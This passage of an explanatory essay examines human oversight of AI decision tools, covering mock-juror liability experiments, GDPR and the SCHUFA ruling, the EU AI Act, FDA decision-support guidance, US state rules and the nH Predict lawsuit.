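An override looks especially bad if the system turns out to have been right. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of an experiment that Bernstein and colleagues published in Nature Health in 2026, 282 people acted as jurors. They read about an emergency department patient who had a brain scan for neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that is dangerous for someone with a brain bleed, suffered permanent brain damage and sued the radiologist.

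In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. In the single-reading version, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) in the two-reading version. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 11 to 33.

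The second reading made the radiologist look more careful but didn't help the patient, because the radiologist missed the same bleed and rejected the same correct advice in both versions. The experiment changed both the number of readings and their order, so it cannot show whether recording one opinion before seeing the AI's result would be enough. More than half of the participants still blamed the radiologist after two readings, and it is unknown whether two readings would help when the AI also misses the problem (AJMC, 2026).

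According to the preprint, an earlier experiment suggested that people blame a radiologist less if they know how often the AI is wrong. A juror who learns that many of its warnings are false alarms can better understand why a careful doctor might reject one.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The woman came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. The table groups both sets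 of results by the dose the doctor gave.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

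In every row, participants rated the same treatment as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. The AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose in the 2020 experiment, but by only 0.42 in the later American sample. Attitudes may have changed, but the samples may also not be comparable, because Tacconelli and colleagues excluded almost half of the American participants, mostly for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

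The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These doctors rated an unusual dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it. The difference in their ratings of the standard dose could easily be due to chance, as could the difference in the German public's ratings of the unusual dose. Neither experiment included opposing expert witnesses or discussion among jurors, which could change how much weight the AI's advice receives in a real trial.

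### The incentive to agree

A doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit depends on two things, as Tobia and colleagues point out: how likely the patient is to come to harm, and how likely a court is to hold the doctor liable if that happens. In an invented example, a doctor thinks that a recommended dose has a 4 percent chance of causing serious harm, and that her own choice has a 3 percent chance. If harm occurs, a court would hold her liable 30 percent of the time if she had followed the advice and 50 percent if she had overridden it. Her legal risk is then

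- following the advice: 0.04 × 0.30 = 1.2 percent
- overriding it: 0.03 × 0.50 = 1.5 percent.

The override is better for the patient but worse for the doctor, because with these figures it lowers her legal risk only if it cuts the chance of harm by more than 40 percent. A clear reason for overriding, such as this morning's kidney test or the patient's account of her nosebleeds, might protect her. A vaguer suspicion that the system has missed something would be harder to defend, even if such suspicions are often right.

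Permanent records can strengthen the incentive to accept an AI's advice. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions store the AI's findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer could find every warning the radiologist rejected. Some doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if they disagreed with an AI's recommendation about a psychiatric patient.

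Doctors who go along with the system to protect themselves will override it less often, both when it is wrong and when it is right. Patients may benefit on average where the system is much more accurate than the doctors, as the knee radiologists' results suggest. But the hospital loses the corrections that only the doctor could have made. It also learns less from its records, because it cannot tell which recommendations doctors thought were right and which they were afraid to reject.

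Asking doctors to record their own opinion before they see the advice would preserve some of this information, and the mock jurors' verdicts suggest that doing so may also protect them. But it creates a new legal risk: if a radiologist records the right diagnosis and then switches to the AI's wrong one, the record proves that she had the right answer and gave it up. The experiment did not test how jurors would judge her. A radiologist who fears being blamed either way might write a first opinion vague enough to fit whatever the AI says, and the record could then not be used to measure her unaided judgement.

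If a system requires a written reason for every override but only one click to agree, a tired doctor has another motive to agree. A hospital could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of decisions, whether or not the doctor followed the advice. Reviewers could then look for both acceptances and overrides that lacked a good reason.

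## What does the law require of the person who decides?

A hospital may choose to review a sample of its doctors' decisions, but the law requires some checks. Which checks it requires depends partly on whether it treats the software's output as advice or as the decision itself.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The obvious way to avoid this rule is to have a person sign each decision, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited that option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about German credit scores.

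A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that estimates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

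A German court asked whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU worked through three conditions:

1. *There must be a decision.* The judges read this word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation did.
3. *It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.* The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

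The judges concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, even if a loan officer handles the application afterwards.

The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually could not explain it because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

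An automated decision of this kind is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Any law that authorises such decisions should include the same rights among its safeguards.

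Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the ruling depends on a finding of fact, namely that the banks refused low-scoring applicants almost automatically. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and as advice at another. If 200 applicants have low scores, a bank that refuses 196 of them looks like the banks in the ruling, while one that refuses 120 probably does not. The judges did not set a percentage of refusals at which a score becomes a decision.

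The refusal rate also doesn't show how much thought the officers gave each case. Officers who investigated every applicant and found the score nearly always right might also refuse 196. To show that its officers really decide, a bank would need other evidence, such as what they looked at and how often they changed a result when an applicant brought new facts.

It is less clear how the ruling applies when one organisation both runs the system and acts on its output, as Ana's bank does. The worry that nobody can explain a decision is weaker there, because the bank can find out how its own system works. The bank still cannot rely on a token signature. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

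### What the AI Act asks of makers and users

The EU's AI Act is based on the assumption that people will oversee high-risk systems, and it regulates what those people need. It divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital or bank that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the provider's design must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies the list to the doctor who approved a full dose of apixaban based on an old kidney test, assuming the system counts as high-risk.

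| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the doctor |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Know that it may not have this morning's results |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Know that she may accept a dose because the system suggested it |
| Interpret the output correctly | See that the dose rests on a test from eight months ago |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Prescribe a lower dose |
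| Intervene or stop the system | Switch off the dose advice, or reach someone who can |

For remote biometric identification, which includes matching a face on camera to a database, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, border and asylum authorities can be exempt. If each person wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 4 percent get past both. If the same pictures mislead both people, the figure could still be 20 percent.

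The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk. Any input data it controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital that copies laboratory results only at night might find it hard to justify giving a dosing system old results.

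The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the responsibility for reducing this bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. Awareness is a weak remedy by itself, since clinicians in one experiment followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Neither article of the Act sets a share of wrong recommendations that overseers must catch, so a hospital could train its staff and give them an override button without ever finding out whether they notice mistakes.

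These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that fall under EU safety law from 2 August 2028.

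The consultancy Donawa reports that medical technology stays under the high-risk rules. That could still change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed making the medical device rules the main framework for such products, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

### The American test: could the clinician check the advice?

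In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors.
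2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it.

Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram fails the first criterion, so it remains a device. Software that warns that warfarin and apixaban are dangerous together can meet all four criteria, in which case it is not a device.

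The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language what data the software needs, how they built and tested it, and on which patients. The output should also identify missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data. A screen that left out the date of the kidney test would make the recommended dose much harder to review.

The FDA does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from regulation as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. It also cites automation bias, which it expects to be worse in urgent situations. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as blood pressure and smoking could be exempt, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

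The FDA's test accounts for the urgency of the decision better than the clinician's workload. Checking a long-term prescription is not urgent, but a doctor with one minute per patient has no more time for it than she would in an emergency. The test also concerns whether the software enables doctors to review its advice, so the FDA can decide that the software is not a device without knowing whether doctors at a particular hospital actually do so.

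An explanation can meet such a test more easily than it can help someone find a mistake. A doctor given a risk score from a machine-learned model, for example, may learn which hospitals supplied the data and how accurate the model was there, but still be unable to tell whether the score is right for a particular patient.

The 2026 guidance is also more permissive than earlier guidance. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements against software that recommends just that option and meets the other criteria. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a summary of the version issued earlier the same month, the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expected more products to reach the market without FDA review. The guidance is not binding, and it does not determine whether a doctor who follows bad advice is liable.

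### State rules for insurers and employers

California has regulated health insurers' decisions more directly since January 2025. Software may help an insurer review a claim, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. The decision must also consider the patient's own medical history, not just an average for similar patients.

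Such a rule specifies who must make the decision but not how much work that requires. California's privacy regulator went further in its rules on automated decisions, which take effect in January 2027 and cover important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Human involvement takes a decision outside these rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. A manager who sees only a score and an "approve" button would fail the second requirement.

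New York City uses a test closer to the one in the SCHUFA ruling. Its law on hiring software applies when an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. In these cases, the employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias.

Illinois regulates the result instead. Since January 2026, employers there have violated the state's civil rights law if their use of AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal has a discriminatory effect, even if a manager approved each decision.

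### Who pays for the harm?

A doctor is usually liable for malpractice if their care fell below that of a reasonable doctor and this caused the harm. Following a system's advice is neither a complete defence nor automatically negligent. If the new kidney result was one click away, a court could well find that a reasonable doctor would have opened it. The hospital often has to pay for its employees' negligence, and a patient may also sue it for its own mistakes, such as a badly designed process.

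A product liability claim against the maker does not depend on carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software is a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the evidence makes likely.

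Suppose the woman's bleed costs her 100,000 euros, and a court attributes 70 percent of the harm to the doctor's mistake and 30 percent to a software defect, the missing date. She can claim the whole 100,000 from the maker, because another person's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability to her. The maker can then try to recover 70,000 from the hospital, if national law allows it. But if the screen had shown the date clearly and the doctor had ignored it, the software might not have been defective, and her claim would be for malpractice.

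The directive partly addresses Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning, because it settles who pays for harm, though not who deserves blame. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effects of the product's ability to learn after sale, so a maker can be liable for behaviour it did not predict.

As of October 2026, the revised rules do not yet apply. They will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put them into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The revised rules cover death, injury, and damage to property and data, so they would not help Ana if she were refused a loan because of a faulty score. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, so national law largely governs claims against careless users.

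US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, so suing its maker can be harder than suing the doctor or the hospital. This could give American doctors more reason to protect themselves by agreeing with the system, since mock jurors judged the same treatment more favorably when the AI had recommended it.

### Can people do what these rules assume?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. Second, requiring oversight that does not work makes governments' use of faulty algorithms look legitimate without making it safe. It also moves responsibility from the officials who chose the algorithm to the front-line worker who approves its output, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

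*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a similar complaint that people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is checking.

The experiments only partly support Green's first claim. The endoscopists assessing colorectal lesions oversaw their device well. The knee radiologists did badly, but mainly because they rejected good advice, whereas oversight policies mostly aim to stop people from accepting bad advice. People can therefore oversee some systems well, though it is hard to predict which.

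That uncertainty is a good reason for Green's remedy. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. These steps would delay its use, which matters if the algorithm is better than current practice. A hospital could reduce the delay by testing oversight on old cases with known outcomes.

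The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had some influence. In interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before fairness.

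They would have had trouble seeing the problem in single cases. In an invented example, a system recommends 60 percent of men and 50 percent of equally qualified women. A manager who reviews 20 of each would expect to see 12 men and 10 women recommended, but nearly a third of the time she would, by chance, see at least as many women as men. An employer with records of 2,000 of each would see about 1,200 men and 1,000 women recommended, a difference that chance could hardly produce.

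A manager may therefore pay full attention and still never notice the bias. Only someone with access to all the records can detect it reliably, so the employer has to do this part of the oversight, even if managers have an override button for each application.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Overseers may also have reasons not to disagree with a system. This is one of the issues in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, and its subsidiary naviHealth. Their program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance within the public programme for older Americans.

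The patients, or their heirs, allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements. The agreements stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The companies deny that the program makes coverage decisions, and the insurer has called it "a guide".

No court has decided who is right. The judge found that federal law blocked several of the state-law claims, but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The case therefore depends on what the insurer promised its customers. In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on which documents the companies must hand over and left the question of how they used the program for later (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2026).

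The companies must produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions, but not its source code or data. They must also produce records on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care. Those records could show whether staff were free in practice to disagree with the program.

Some published evidence suggests pressure, though it is not a court's finding. According to a report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, cited by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The higher rate does not show that the additional denials were wrong or that the program caused them.

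The other, a report by the health news site STAT, claimed that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the program projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If the goal applied to each patient, a coordinator who thought someone needed two more days could not have extended the stay and still met the goal. If it applied to an average over many patients, she could have extended one stay but would have had to shorten others.

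An answer is still far off. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking to proceed as a class action, and planned for the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may be postponed. On 1 September, the magistrate judge let the companies amend their answer to the complaint and asked both sides to propose extensions to other deadlines, according to the court's record in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026).

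### What the organisation has to provide

A person can carry out a duty to oversee only if her employer gives her the means, and time is the easiest of these to check. If reviewing a recommendation properly takes three minutes, a doctor with forty recommendations needs two hours. If she has only forty minutes, she can review about 13. Her hospital would do better to have her review the 13 where the system is least reliable or a mistake would do most harm than to have her sign all forty without reviewing them properly.

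She also needs information that the recommendation does not contain, including how old its data are, what data are missing and how often the system has been wrong about similar patients. The hospital has to supply some of this, since the provider cannot know how the system performs on the hospital's own patients.

When a system's error affects many cases, the person who decides must have a way to stop it in all of them. A doctor who finds that the system is using old kidney tests can correct one prescription, but the other patients are still at risk unless she can reach someone with the power to suspend the system.

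People must also be able to disagree with the system without penalty. A target, a bonus or a manager who questions only the overrides can put pressure on them to agree. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be no better. If a system is wrong in 5 of 100 cases and staff must override 10, at least five of those overrides will reject correct advice. It would be fairer to judge each decision by what the person knew at the time, whether or not she followed the system.

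An organisation can test all this by planting mistakes and recording how many the staff catch, how long they have for each one, whether their corrections take effect, and whether anyone gets into trouble for correcting a mistake.
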